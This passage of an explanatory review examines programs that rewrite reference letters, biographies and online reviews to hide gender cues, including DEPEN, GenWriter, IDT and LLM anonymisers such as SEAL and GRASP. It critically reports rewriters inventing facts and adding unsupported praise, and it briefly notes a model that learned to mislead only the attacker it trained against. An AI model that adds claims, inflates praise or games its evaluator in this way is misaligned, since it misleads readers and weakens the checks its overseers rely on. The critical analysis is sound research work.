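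They also couldn't tell why the letters differed. The women may have been warmer, or the referees may have thought men and women equally warm but felt more comfortable saying so about a woman. Deleting "warm" discards a fact about the women in the first case, but makes the letters easier to compare in the second. A rewriter given only one letter can't determine which case applies.

Other researchers contrast *standout* words, such as "superb", with *grindstone* words, such as "conscientious", which *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* explains as words about being hardworking. In a well-known study of letters for medical faculty by Trix and Psenka, the nouns "accomplishment" and "achievement" occurred in 13% of the letters for men and 3% of those for women, according to *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*

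More recent evidence is mixed. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* covers 431 letters for applicants to neurology training and reports no significant gender differences in its main analysis. Full professors used more gendered language about men, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons. *Picture an Astronomer* (2025), a guide to keeping talented people in astrophysics, concludes that the bias is hard to quantify because studies of reference letters use such different methods.

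### What language models praise

Language models can reproduce the same pattern. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots, ChatGPT and Alpaca, male and female versions of biographies and asked for reference letters. ChatGPT described a woman as "great to work with" and a man with the same career details as "a standout in the industry". Across 6,028 ChatGPT letters, the men's had a larger share of agentic sentences. The published statistics imply a modest gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation, if half the letters were about women. The measurement was also rough, and *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) criticises the classifier behind it as inaccurate on individual sentences.

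Wan and colleagues also examined sentences that the biographies did not support, using an entailment classifier to check each sentence of a letter against the biography. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences about men were more positive than the men's letters as a whole, and its unsupported sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole. A model that fills gaps in a description can therefore add new gender cues.

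Later tests of models also disagree. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes a study in which GPT-3.5 used more agentic terms for men and more communal ones for women. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, which examined letters for orthopaedic surgeons, reports no significant differences in length or in broad measures of language. It did find subtle differences in a few categories, including words about helping others, but it is unclear whether these would matter to anyone reading applications.

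Descriptions can use similar amounts of warm and ambitious language for men and women and still reveal gender. Leininger and colleagues had language models write German résumés for both. The men's and women's résumés had broadly similar numbers of agentic and communal words, yet the word *Fachkraft* helped to reveal the assigned gender.

### Why a list of feminine compliments won't work

The words that reveal gender in real letters don't follow the stereotypes very closely, so replacing the compliments that people associate with women can remove the wrong words. Alexander and colleagues found that "delightful" and "wonderful" made their classifiers more likely to predict a woman, as one might expect, but "respectful" and "humble" made them more likely to predict a man. Those last two were also among the adjectives most typical of men in ChatGPT's letters, along with "kind", which Madera and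 colleagues had counted as communal. A program that deleted "kind" as a feminine cue would remove a compliment that, in some collections, is more typical of men.

The same analysis shows what the deletions can cost. Masking "leadership" changed one classifier's guess from man to woman nine times, and from woman to man three times. That is a weak cue, but "leadership" may be the most valuable word in the letter. Masking "stellar" changed the guess from woman to man three times and hardly ever the reverse, although standout praise is supposed to be typical of men's letters. (Such small counts could easily come out differently in another set of letters.)

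Alexander and colleagues masked the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender. They acknowledge that hiding such cues would inevitably hide candidates' good qualities and important experiences too, and that the gaps make the letters more suitable for programs than for people. They did not measure how much praise the masking removed.

Replacing a compliment with a synonym can remove the gender cue and keep the praise when the cue comes from the word rather than the quality it describes. If referees like men and women equally but call only the women "delightful", then "very likeable" keeps the praise and removes the cue. But if referees mention likeability more often for women, every accurate synonym is also a cue. The rewriter then has to leave the cue in, delete the compliment, or praise the candidate for another quality, which the referee may not believe the candidate has. The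 same limit applies to other facts correlated with gender, such as military service.

### Changing what happened

An early program for changing how texts portray people openly altered the events they described. In *PowerTransformer*, Ma, Sap and colleagues (2020) wanted to make female characters in film scripts more active. Their program masked the verbs that made a character seem active or passive, and a language model filled the gaps with verbs of the desired type. In one example, "Mey daydreamed about being a doctor" becomes a sentence in which Mey pursues her dream. They argued that a plain paraphrase would leave her just as passive.

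This change is acceptable in fiction, where the writer can decide that Mey did more than dream, but in a reference letter it would be a false claim. The program also turned "Allie was failing science class" into a sentence in which she was taking the class. Its rewrites still had an average BERTScore of 0.96, so a high average does little to rule out such changes.

### How DEPEN rewrites a letter

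DEPEN, which He and colleagues presented in 2021, is meant to keep the meaning and change only what reveals gender. The name is short for "Detect and Perturb to Neutralize". They tested it on letters for applicants to graduate study in computer science at the University of California San Diego, with 22,201 letters for training classifiers and 6,969 for testing. It rewrites one sentence at a time:

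1. A classifier learns to guess the applicant's gender from a sentence.
2. The program reads off the classifier's *attention*, a set of weights that roughly indicate how much each word contributed to the guess. It masks the words with the highest weights.
3. BART, a language model that the researchers trained to restore masked sentences, begins writing a complete sentence from the words that remain.
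4. While BART writes, the program repeatedly adjusts the vectors inside it so that the predicted gender moves towards 50/50. Between adjustments, BART runs normally, which keeps the sentence fluent.

When He and colleagues left out the last step, "this lovely girl" became "this young man", which replaces one gender with the other.

The adjustments work by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the prediction is from the target. If $C$ is the set of gender categories, $|C|$ is how many there are, and $p(a \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to category $a$ after reading the new sentence $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

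$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{a \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \log p(a \mid \tilde{x})$$

With two categories, the loss is the average of $-\log p(\text{woman})$ and $-\log p(\text{man})$. In natural logarithms, it is 0.69 when the classifier gives each gender 50%, 1.20 when it gives one of them 90%, and 2.31 when it gives one of them 99%. The program calculates which small changes to BART's vectors would lower the loss and makes them.

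Nothing in this formula refers to the candidate's merits, so praise survives only if the masking leaves it alone or BART can infer it from the surrounding words. The masking also removes a fixed percentage of the words in every sentence. At 20%, a twenty-word sentence with no gender cue would still lose four words. The researchers tried 10%, 20% and 30% and found that the choice made little difference.

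A 50/50 target is also wrong when the groups are unequal. If three quarters of the applicants are men and the classifier has learned this, it will give a sentence with no gender cues a 75% chance of describing a man. Rewriting the sentence to lower that estimate to 50% would make it sound slightly more like a sentence about a woman.

### Did the praise survive?

He and colleagues compared DEPEN with simpler versions of it and with other methods, including adversarial training, which teaches a model to reproduce sentences while making gender hard to detect in its vectors. The table gives the accuracy of a gender classifier, the BLEU score against the original sentences, and the accuracy of a classifier that predicted whether the university had admitted the applicant.

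| Version | Gender accuracy | BLEU | Admission accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 0.925 | 1.000 | 0.632 |
| Fixed replacement rules | 0.740 | 0.876 | 0.633 |
| Masking and refilling, without adjustments | 0.755 | 0.445 | 0.617 |
| Adjustments, without masking | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Full DEPEN | 0.516 | 0.636 | 0.630 |
| Adversarial training | 0.920 | 0.398 | 0.582 |

On these numbers, DEPEN does very well, though the gender accuracies come from the easier test, with a classifier trained on original letters. It brings gender accuracy close to 0.5, as the version without masking does, but its sentences stay much closer to the originals. The fixed rules stay closer still, because they change little except explicit cues, and they leave much more gender information behind. (Oddly, full DEPEN has a higher BLEU score than masking and refilling alone, although the adjustments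 might be expected to move the text further from the original. He and colleagues don't explain this.)

The admission scores are weaker evidence that DEPEN kept the useful content, since even the version without masking, whose output was often nonsensical, scored 0.587. DEPEN lost only 0.002, compared with 0.045 for that version, but intermediate scores don't reliably reflect how much meaning was lost. Adversarial training scored 0.582, slightly worse than the version without masking, though the examples of its output are mostly recognisable copies of the original sentences.

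When the experiment was repeated with nationality as the attribute to hide, the version without masking scored 0.625 for admission, better than four of the six other rewriters. So the admission score could stay the same while a letter lost most of its praise.

The examples are more informative. One referee wrote that an applicant's humility and other personal attributes were "adorable". DEPEN changed this to "praiseworthy", which suits the sentence and is just as favourable. Adversarial training changed "adorable" to "third". DEPEN had no instruction to preserve sentiment, so it presumably relied on nearby words such as "excellent". That would be harder in a sentence whose only compliment was the masked word.

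DEPEN did less well on the rest of that sentence. It turned "Her" into "Heragur's", a name that doesn't exist, and the misspelt "at ributes" into "at work". He et al. describe the invented name as a way of compensating for a gendered word, but a reader would wonder who Heragur is.

In another letter, a referee praised a student's practice teaching for making "this lovely girl really popular in classroom". DEPEN changed this to "this young student really shine in classroom". Both versions are favourable, and an employer might prefer the second. But DEPEN replaced a claim that the student was popular with a claim that she performed brilliantly, which the referee didn't make. DEPEN also added "young", although a reader could infer it from "girl".

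In the most worrying example, a referee wrote that an applicant "is not a keen lover of basketball, but also plays it with skills", probably meaning "not only a keen lover". DEPEN changed this to "not a keen learner of sports". He et al. call the replacements suitable, but someone skimming graduate school applications might well stop at "not a keen learner".

DEPEN can change an opinion even when gender isn't involved. When He and colleagues used it to hide whether a book review was about a children's book or a mystery, it changed one reviewer's "I didn't really get this one" to "I don't really like this one". The reviewer had said they were confused, but the rewrite says they disliked the book. The accuracy of predicting the reviews' ratings fell from 0.655 to 0.617, a larger drop than for admissions, but this average doesn't show which reviews changed.

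### Borrowing sentences from the other gender

GenWriter, a 2025 system by Soundararajan and Delany, rewrites women's biographies using sentences from men's biographies, and vice versa. If men and women are described with the same kinds of sentences, the style should reveal less about gender. GenWriter aims to remove only the implicit cues and leaves names and pronouns unchanged, so a human reader still knows the person's gender.

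The researchers collected 500 biographies of nurses and surgeons and had GPT-4o turn each sentence into a template. For example, "She graduated with honours in 2006" becomes "[He/She] graduated with honours in [Year]". To rewrite a sentence about a woman's education, GenWriter finds the most similar template about a man's education, and GPT-4o fills in the blanks with details from the woman's biography. If no template is similar enough, GenWriter keeps the original sentence.

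For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rewrite the same biographies without templates. They told it to revise a woman's biography the way a man would write it, or a man's the way a woman would, without changing the name or pronouns. This is a strange way to ask for less gendered text, because it encourages imitation of how men and women supposedly write. The instructions also didn't tell GPT-4o to keep every fact or avoid adding praise, so the result doesn't show how well it could have removed gender cues while preserving the meaning.

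Soundararajan and Delany trained a classifier to tell nurses from surgeons, using 300 biographies in their original form or in one of the rewritten forms. They then tested it on 9,764 biographies that nobody had rewritten. The *gender gap* is the share of men in an occupation that the classifier identifies correctly, minus the share of women. They did not test whether anyone could guess gender from the rewritten biographies.

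| Training biographies | Accuracy | Gender gap for nurses | Gender gap for surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.55% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | 85.11% | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | 89.15% | −0.01 | 0.03 |

With the original biographies, the classifier recognised female nurses better than male ones and male surgeons better than female ones. GenWriter shrank both gaps with almost no loss of accuracy. Soundararajan and Delany describe this as cutting the bias by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons.

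Those percentages are less precise than they look. Each gap is reported to only two decimal places, so the true reduction for nurses could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. The test set had only 502 male nurses, so a change of 0.01 in the share identified correctly is about five people. With 300 training biographies, 75 for each combination of gender and occupation, a different sample might have produced noticeably different gaps. The paper reports one figure for each version and no range from repeated runs.

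The experiment is evidence that GenWriter can produce fairer training data for this task, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a rewritten biography represents the person well. A biography can get several facts wrong and still help a classifier learn what nurses' biographies look like. The drop in accuracy for GPT-4o needn't mean that it lost facts, because a classifier trained on its polished prose may do worse on ordinary biographies.

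### Details and compliments nobody supplied

GenWriter's own examples contain claims that the originals don't support. One surgeon's biography says that her patients rate her highly. GenWriter's version says they give her "an average of [Rating] stars out of [Total]". The biography mentions no stars, so GPT-4o left the numbers blank, as instructed. GenWriter also added a specialisation to a nurse's master's degree, again leaving a blank for the detail. Another surgeon had listed "CCST (Ireland)", a certificate of specialist training, and GenWriter added that it was in vascular surgery. This is a reasonable guess, since he is a vascular surgeon, but it adds a claim about a medical qualification that isn't in the original.

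Blanks make more sense as questions to a biography's subject than as part of the published text, where they would look absurd. Soundararajan and Delany describe them as suggestions of what a biography of someone of the other gender would typically include. In *Reducing Gender Cues in Biographies through Text Rewriting using GenWriter*, Soundararajan criticises earlier methods for producing text that is unsuitable as suggestions for people. If men's biographies state a specialisation more often, asking women for theirs makes men's and women's biographies more alike by adding facts instead of deleting them. This could also help when the cue is a trait such as likeability. If an employer asks every referee how well the candidate gets on with colleagues, the answer is a weaker sign that the candidate is a woman, and no one has to remove it.

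GPT-4o on its own left no blanks but added compliments. It changed an "orthopedic surgeon with advanced training in spinal surgery" to a "highly skilled" one and dropped the mention of advanced training. It called other surgeons "distinguished" or "dedicated", and added a phrase about proficiency and dedication to the description of the surgeon whose patients rated her highly. In the published examples it did this for both men and women, so the added praise may do little to favour either gender, but it makes praise less useful. If every surgeon is described as highly skilled, the phrase can't help anyone choose between them, and a surgeon whose referee really wrote it loses an advantage.

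Soundararajan and Delany noticed the added words but were concerned that "skilled" and "dedicated" appear on lists of gendered language. They did not count the compliments or the unsupported details in either set of rewrites. They could have used Wan and colleagues' entailment test, which already existed. With the original biography as the evidence, it should flag both "highly skilled" and the missing star rating.

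*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) provides the closest recent measurement of praise before and after rewriting, though it does not study gender. It uses a dictionary that links words to emotions to compare human and machine revisions of student-style argumentative essays about self-driving cars. Human revisions typically changed the amount of language in any emotional category by less than 5%. Language models increased positive language by 37% to 54%, words related to trust by 17% to 53%, and negative language by 24% to 38%, so the essays became more emotional overall as well as more favourable.

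Reference letters might behave differently, because they are already full of praise and leave less room for more. Counting positive words with a dictionary also doesn't show whether "excellent" describes the candidate or the laboratory. But studies of gender rewriting could easily copy the comparison with human editors. If careful people can neutralise a letter without making it warmer, a program that adds a third more positive words is making unnecessary changes. Models much stronger than GPT-4o are now available, and a plain instruction to add no praise might solve much of the problem. No one seems to have published a test of this on letters or biographies.

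A program could also leave the decision to the referee. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observe that language models tend to scatter many edits through a text and noticeably change its meaning, whereas people make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest separate changes to individual sentences, which a writer can accept or reject one by one. They worked on rude or otherwise inappropriate arguments, but the same method would suit reference letters. The referee, who would know whether the student had been popular, brilliant or both, could accept "praiseworthy" for "adorable" and reject "not a keen learner".

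## Can a writer's gender be hidden while a review keeps its meaning and sentiment?

Rewriting a review nearly always preserves its star rating, but often leaves clues to the writer's gender. When a program does cause a gender classifier to get the writer's gender wrong, it may do so by adding a false detail, such as a mention of a wife the writer doesn't have.

Reviews are in some ways easier to rewrite than reference letters. The writer is available to check each change, and most of the claims are about things like a delivery or a meal, so a mistake is less likely to keep someone from getting a job. But most of the gender cues are implicit, so a rewriter has to find them in words the reviewer chose for other reasons.

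### How word choice reveals a writer

Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, collected posts by 945,951 Twitter users and reviews by 432,983 Yelp users. They inferred each user's gender from their first name and listed the words most typical of each gender. On Yelp, these included "wifey" and "girlfriend" for men and "hubby" and "boyfriend" for women. Such words describe the writer's partner, so inferring the writer's own gender from them gives the wrong answer for anyone in a same-sex couple.

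Other words revealed gender through topic, such as "fairways" and "firearms" for men and "leggings" and "mani/pedi" for women. Others revealed it through style, such as "bro" and "dude" for men and "omg" and "looooove" for women. Style is the easiest of these to change without changing a claim. Reddy and Knight suggest that a classifier would probably attribute "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!" to a woman and "dude I'm so stoked" to a man, though both express the same excitement.

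Topics are much harder to change. Before testing their program, the researchers removed reviews of any business where more than 80% of the reviewers were of one gender, because "attempting to obfuscate them without distorting their message is futile". Their results therefore leave out reviews of nail salons and barbers, which would lose the most meaning if the writer's gender were hidden.

Word lists like these describe averages, which fit some people badly. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, grouped 14,000 Twitter users by their style and interests. Many groups were mostly one gender, but their word choices sometimes contradicted the overall pattern for that gender. A rewriter that removes typically feminine words may therefore do little to hide the gender of a woman who never used them.

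Classifiers can often identify a writer's gender from text. Reddy and Knight's classifiers correctly guessed the gender of 74.7% of Yelp users and 69.7% of Twitter users, where chance was 50%. Faustini and colleagues tested two models on single reviews from the site Trustpilot. A small language model trained for the task was right 73.0% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that they prompted but did not train, was right 67.4% of the time.

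### Swapping words, translating and masking

Reddy and Knight's program replaces one word at a time. The user chooses a target gender, and the program scores how strongly each word $w$ is associated with the target $y_1$ rather than the other gender $y_2$:

$$\text{Assoc}(w, y_1) = \text{nPMI}(w, y_1) - \text{nPMI}(w, y_2)$$

$$\text{nPMI}(w, y) = \log\frac{P(w,y)}{P(w)\,P(y)} \Big/ -\log P(w,y)$$

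The first logarithm compares how often the word and the gender occur together to how often they would if unrelated. Dividing by the second keeps the score between −1 and 1. If a word's association with the target is negative, the program looks for words with similar vectors and a stronger association with the target. It then picks the one that best fits the two words on either side.

The user can also set how similar a replacement must be to the original. The table shows how often a classifier predicted the target gender when every user targeted the gender opposite their own.

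| Minimum similarity | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: target gender predicted | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: target gender predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 25.3% | 0% | 30.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 61.2% | 2.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.8 | 4.6% | 65.3% | 5.9% | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 91.9% | 15.2% | 77.8% |

Allowing looser replacements fooled the classifier more often. The 61.2% on Yelp is surprising because the program changed fewer than one word in a hundred. Much of the evidence of gender there probably comes from a few words like "wife". "Wife" and "husband" also have similar vectors, so each is an obvious replacement for the other. For example, the program changed "My wife and I can't wait to go back" to "My husband and I can't wait to go back!"

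Some of the other changes were harmless, such as "friend" to "buddy" and "outstanding" to "amazing". Others changed the facts. "I like burgers a lot" became "I like paninis a lot", and people from Lafayette became people from Plano. Reddy and Knight thought that most substitutions kept the overall meaning intact, but they based this on their own informal check and left a proper human evaluation for later work.

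*Back-translation* can rephrase whole sentences, which swapping words can't do. It translates a text into another language and back, and aims to keep the meaning but lose the writer's style. In 2019 Xu and colleagues added a classifier that predicts gender. As Faustini and colleagues describe the method, it first translates reviews into French and back to produce pairs of originals and paraphrases. It then trains a rewriter on those pairs, using the classifier's feedback to push the output towards the other gender.

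Such training is unstable and can lead to *mode collapse*, where the rewriter produces much the same output whatever the input. This happened when Faustini and colleagues rebuilt the method to hide reviewers' locations, and only 13% of the reviews kept their rating. Their version for hiding gender didn't collapse, but it worked hardly better than ordinary back-translation.

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, tried to keep more of the original. Their program masks the words that most influence a gender classifier, and a language model fills the gaps. Masking alone loses the content of the missing word, so "kid-friendly for all the mothers" might become "kid-friendly for all the children". To prevent this, a second model, trained to keep the content but not the gender, condenses the original sentence into one vector, which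 the program uses when it fills each gap.

Researchers tested a new method on Yelp sentences by women, aiming to make them look as if men had written them. A classifier attributed 43.2% of the rewritten sentences to men, compared with 17.8% of the originals. An older method based on back-translation reached 68.8%, but its output was the least similar to the originals of the seven methods, scoring 95.5 out of 100 against 99.1 for the new one. Even a program that only deleted and refilled words scored 98.7, so it is hard to judge from these numbers how much better the new method preserves meaning. Faustini and colleagues later tried to train the system on their own texts and gave up when it turned "draw the curtains, just like that" into "draw the sword, barlow barlow barlow".

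### How IDT chooses its words

IDT, short for "Interpretable Dual-Task", is Faustini and colleagues' own method from 2025. It goes back to swapping single words, but tries to leave alone the words that express the reviewer's opinion:

1. The researchers train two auxiliary classifiers, one to guess the writer's gender and one to guess whether the rating is bad, mixed or good. These stand in for the classifiers a stranger might use.
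2. For each review, IDT estimates how much each word contributed to each of the two guesses.
3. It selects the words that contributed to the gender guess but not to the rating guess.
4. It looks up the words with the most similar vectors to each selected word.
5. It tries random combinations of these replacements, changing more words as it goes, and rejects any that would alter a word's part of speech. A noun can only replace a noun.
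6. It picks the version that makes the auxiliary gender classifier most confident of the wrong gender.

The researchers then give that version to two separate target classifiers, which IDT hasn't used before. If $f_g$ and $f_r$ are the target classifiers' guesses for gender and rating, the rewrite $x'$ of a review $x$ counts as a success when

$$f_g(x') \neq f_g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f_r(x') = f_r(x)$$

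*Rewrite success* is the share of reviews that meet both conditions, and *utility retention* is the share that meet the second. The researchers used the 3,509 of 5,000 Trustpilot test reviews for which the target classifiers had originally predicted both gender and rating correctly.

| Method | Reviews with a rewrite to test | Rewrite success | Ratings retained | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
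| IDT | 922 | 45.4% | 99.9% | about 419 |
| TextFooler | 3,116 | 32.3% | 99.1% | about 1,005 |
| ZSTS | 3,501 | 30.7% | 95.3% | about 1,070 |
| GPT-4o mini | not reported | 16.8% | 99.6% | unknown |
| Adversarial back-translation | 3,501 | 12.1% | 98.5% | about 424 |
| Plain back-translation | 3,490 | 11.7% | 98.7% | about 407 |

TextFooler swaps words for supposed synonyms but does nothing specific to protect the rating. ZSTS, a program for removing personal information, replaces unusual words.

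IDT has the highest percentages, but they cover only the 922 reviews for which it found a candidate. The last column multiplies each success rate by the number of reviews it covers. By that count, IDT succeeded on about 12% of the 3,509 reviews, almost the same as plain back-translation, and TextFooler succeeded on about 29%. If GPT-4o mini produced a rewrite for nearly every review, as a chatbot normally would, its 16.8% would be about 590 reviews, also more than IDT. Most reviewers who tried IDT would get no help, though a reviewer might still prefer it because it would be less annoying than a program that usually makes useless suggestions.

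Protecting the words that matter for the rating made little difference here. Without that step, IDT still retained 99.6% of ratings. Most Trustpilot reviews probably express their opinion in several places, so changing one word rarely makes a good review look bad.

IDT's success also depended on the auxiliary classifiers resembling the target classifier. All were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. When the target was a version of GPT-2 instead, success fell from 45.4% to 26.2%. GPT-4o mini guessed the gender correctly for 58.5% of IDT's rewrites, compared with 67.4% of ordinary test reviews. The two sets contain different reviews, so the drop only roughly indicates IDT's effect. If the two genders were about equally common, someone with a chatbot could apparently still guess better than chance.

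### What people made of the rewrites

Faustini and colleagues also paid people to judge rewritten texts. One task used 50 originals, some from Trustpilot and some from essays by learners of English, along with rewrites by three of the methods. Three people judged each text. For the Trustpilot texts, they decided whether the review was positive or negative.

People classified all of the original reviews correctly, along with 96.9% of TextFooler's rewrites, 96.1% of IDT's and 92.1% of those from adversarial back-translation. The researchers had picked only successful rewrites, which a classifier had already given the same rating as the originals. An unchanged rating therefore didn't guarantee that people could still tell what the reviewer thought. With so few reviews, the differences between methods mean little, and the reviews may have come from the experiments on age and location as well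 as gender.

In a second task, people rated grammar and fluency from 1 to 5. Reviews rewritten by IDT averaged 3.80, below the originals' 4.16. Those rewritten by adversarial back-translation averaged 4.26, perhaps because it corrects spelling mistakes as it rephrases. No one asked the raters whether the rewritten reviews made the same claims as the originals or praised the company as strongly.

### A wife, some dudes and some weapons

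The published examples suggest that the answers would have been less favorable. One reviewer praised the flowers that "my sister" had received, which were in "lovely condition". IDT changed these phrases to "my wife" and "lush condition". The gender classifier went from 97.0% confident that the writer was a woman to 98.6% confident that the writer was a man. The rewrite did very well on every automatic measure, with an unchanged rating and a BERTScore of 0.989, but it now says that the flowers went to a different person and that the writer is married to a woman.

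Another reviewer planned to order more items "for my cats". IDT changed "my cats" to "my dudes", with a BERTScore of 0.988. This change is less harmful because few readers would choose a shop based on another customer's pets, but someone looking for cat food would no longer learn that the shop was worth trying.

IDT also changed the company name in "I would certainly recommend parcel hero" to "parcel entertainer", so the review no longer identifies the company it recommends. The researchers suggest forbidding changes to names. This would be an easy way to protect company names, but it would not protect common nouns such as "sister" and "cat".

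The other methods did no better on the same sentences. ZSTS turned the Parcel Hero recommendation into "i would simply join some deliveries not use these weapons", although it retained 95.3% of ratings across the gender test. BAE, another program that replaces words, changed the flowers from "lovely" to "decent". Both words are positive, so a classifier with only three categories can easily miss that the praise is much fainter.

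GPT-4o mini made a different mistake. The researchers had told it to change the author's gender, but it changed the gender of the person who got the flowers, turning the sister into a brother and "she said" into "he mentioned".

### Hiding gender and reversing it

The wife and the brother are partly the result of what the researchers asked for. Faustini and colleagues' measure rewards a rewrite only if the classifier's guess becomes wrong, and they instructed GPT-4o mini to make the author's gender "different". The task was therefore to suggest the other gender rather than to hide the writer's.

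One of IDT's failures shows the difference. In a review saying an order was "delivered 2 days later", IDT changed "delivered" to "touched". The classifier's estimate of the probability that the writer was a woman fell from 63.0% to 53.6%. That is nearly perfect if the aim is to leave a reader unsure, although "touched" makes little sense in this context. The change counted as a failure because the classifier still guessed the writer's gender correctly, while the review with the invented wife counted as a success.

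The measure also underrates good hiding methods. If half the reviews were by men and half by women, a rewriter that removed every trace of gender would score only about 50%. A perfect score would require consistently suggesting the wrong gender, and anyone who knew this could work out the right one. DEPEN, the program for reference letters, avoided this problem by aiming for 50/50.

Some people do want to suggest the other gender. Reddy and Knight mention women who present themselves as men on online forums to keep their authority or avoid harassment, and their program lets users choose. Someone who writes "my wife" to mislead a harasser has decided that the false detail is justified, but a reviewer has made no such decision when a program adds the phrase because it scores well.

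*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives language models a rule for telling the two apart. A rewriter may generalise or remove information but not invent any. "My husband and I" can become "my partner and I", or just "I", but not "my wife and I". Under this rule, the sister could have become a sibling, which is true whoever wrote the review. TextBugger, one of the methods that IDT outscored, made that change.

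Another approach is to choose the suggested gender at random. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) lists randomising private attributes among recent methods of anonymising text. If a program tossed a coin for each review, a stranger who knew the method would learn nothing about the writer's gender from the suggested one, so reversing the guess would not help. However, about half the reviews would still suggest the wrong gender.

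Newer tests can still treat a reversed guess about the writer as evidence that information has been hidden. In one of its tasks, *Adaptive Text Anonymization* counts a rewrite as private whenever a language model's guess about the writer changes, even if it changes from wrong to right.

### Language models as anonymisers

Most recent work uses language models for the whole task. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) had one model infer personal facts about a writer and explain its reasoning. A second model then edited the text to remove the clues, and the first tried again on the edited version, for up to five rounds. The explanations give this method an advantage over a fixed classifier because they can identify a whole phrase or an implication instead of a single word.

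They tested the method on 426 real Reddit profiles, covering eight attributes such as age, sex, location and occupation. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the attributes correctly from the original comments. A commercial Microsoft tool that masks names and places reduced this to 66.3%. When GPT-4 both guessed the attributes and edited the comments to hide them, the figure fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five.

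The texts also lost some meaning with each round. Fifty people rated texts from a separate, synthetic collection on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three, while readability stayed at about 0.9. Staab and colleagues tested sex as one of the eight attributes but plotted those results without discussing the numbers.

Using a company's model to protect private writing means sharing that writing with the company, so later researchers trained small models that run on the writer's own computer. But *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that this kind of repeated editing can destroy a text's usefulness when a small model does it.

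Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a small model called SEAL on examples of GPT-4o's rewriting. On one set of synthetic comments, GPT-4 correctly guessed the writer's gender for 86.9% of the original comments, 68.9% after GPT-4o had rewritten them, and 49.2% after three rounds of rewriting by SEAL. SEAL scored 0.67 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4o.

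In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) went further by directly rewarding a small model for rewrites from which an attacker could not guess personal information. Privacy counted for 90% of the reward and everything else for 10%, with penalties for rewrites that were too short or too different from the original. They published their results in August 2026 and used a newer attacker, GLM-5. The hard set contains comments in which the personal information is embedded in the context.

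| Rewriter | Gender guessed, main set | Meaning kept, main set | Gender guessed, hard set | Meaning kept, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 62.3% | 0.87 | 59.5% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.0% | 0.76 | 57.1% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 0.75 | 73.8% | 0.72 |
| SEAL, most private round | 41.7% | 0.47 | 61.9% | 0.45 |
| GRASP, best overall round | 41.7% | 0.61 | 57.1% | 0.48 |
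| GRASP, most private round | 25.0% | 0.42 | 50.0% | 0.36 |

The rewriters that removed more gender information generally kept less of the meaning, but not always. On the hard set, Claude Haiku 4.5 hid gender exactly as well as GRASP did in its best overall round and kept much more of the meaning. GRASP's overall *utility* score on the main set in that round was fairly good, at 0.82, but this score averages meaning, readability and freedom from invented content, and a readability score of 0.99 offset a meaning score of 0.61.

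The meaning scores don't measure the effect of hiding gender alone, because the rewriting programs were hiding all eight attributes at once. A comment may have lost its meaning because the program removed the writer's city or job. Someone who only wants to hide their gender could probably keep more of the meaning, but none of these studies tested that.

The gender figures are also rough. They appear to be based on only about 60 comments labelled for gender in the main set and 40 in the hard one, so a single comment can change a result by about two percentage points. GRASP's figures may be based on fewer, since the attacker's accuracy for place of birth oddly rose from 32% to 50% after GRASP's rewriting. GRASP's 25.0% for gender doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker usually guessed wrong, because an attacker that declines to guess isn't correct either, and declining would suggest that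 gender was well hidden.

Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also tried rewarding a model for making the attacker guess wrong. They found that it learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker it trained against, so a stronger attacker could still find them. On the hard set, GLM-5 guessed 43.0% of all attributes correctly after this training, compared with 37.7% when any confident guess, right or wrong, reduced the reward. Some of that gap may exist because the model rewarded for wrong guesses changed the text less, as it also had a higher utility score (0.84 against 0.77).

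All the rewriters in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, or build on models that do, and much stronger models existed by December 2026. Better models should make fewer clumsy substitutions. But they are also better at guessing a writer's gender, and a review posted today will still be online when next year's models are released. None of these studies measured sentiment separately, so they don't show whether an angry review was still as angry after rewriting.

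A better rewriter also can't do much when the topic itself suggests the writer's gender. Staab and colleagues describe a writer who discussed her preferred shade of lipstick. The anonymiser removed every mention of her sex, but GPT-4 still guessed from the topic alone that she was a woman. They weren't sure whether to call her sex hidden, since the guess came from a stereotype and not from anything she had disclosed. She could perhaps have talked about cosmetics in general in a conversation, but she would have to mention the lipstick in a review of it.

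## What changes when the grammar itself marks gender?

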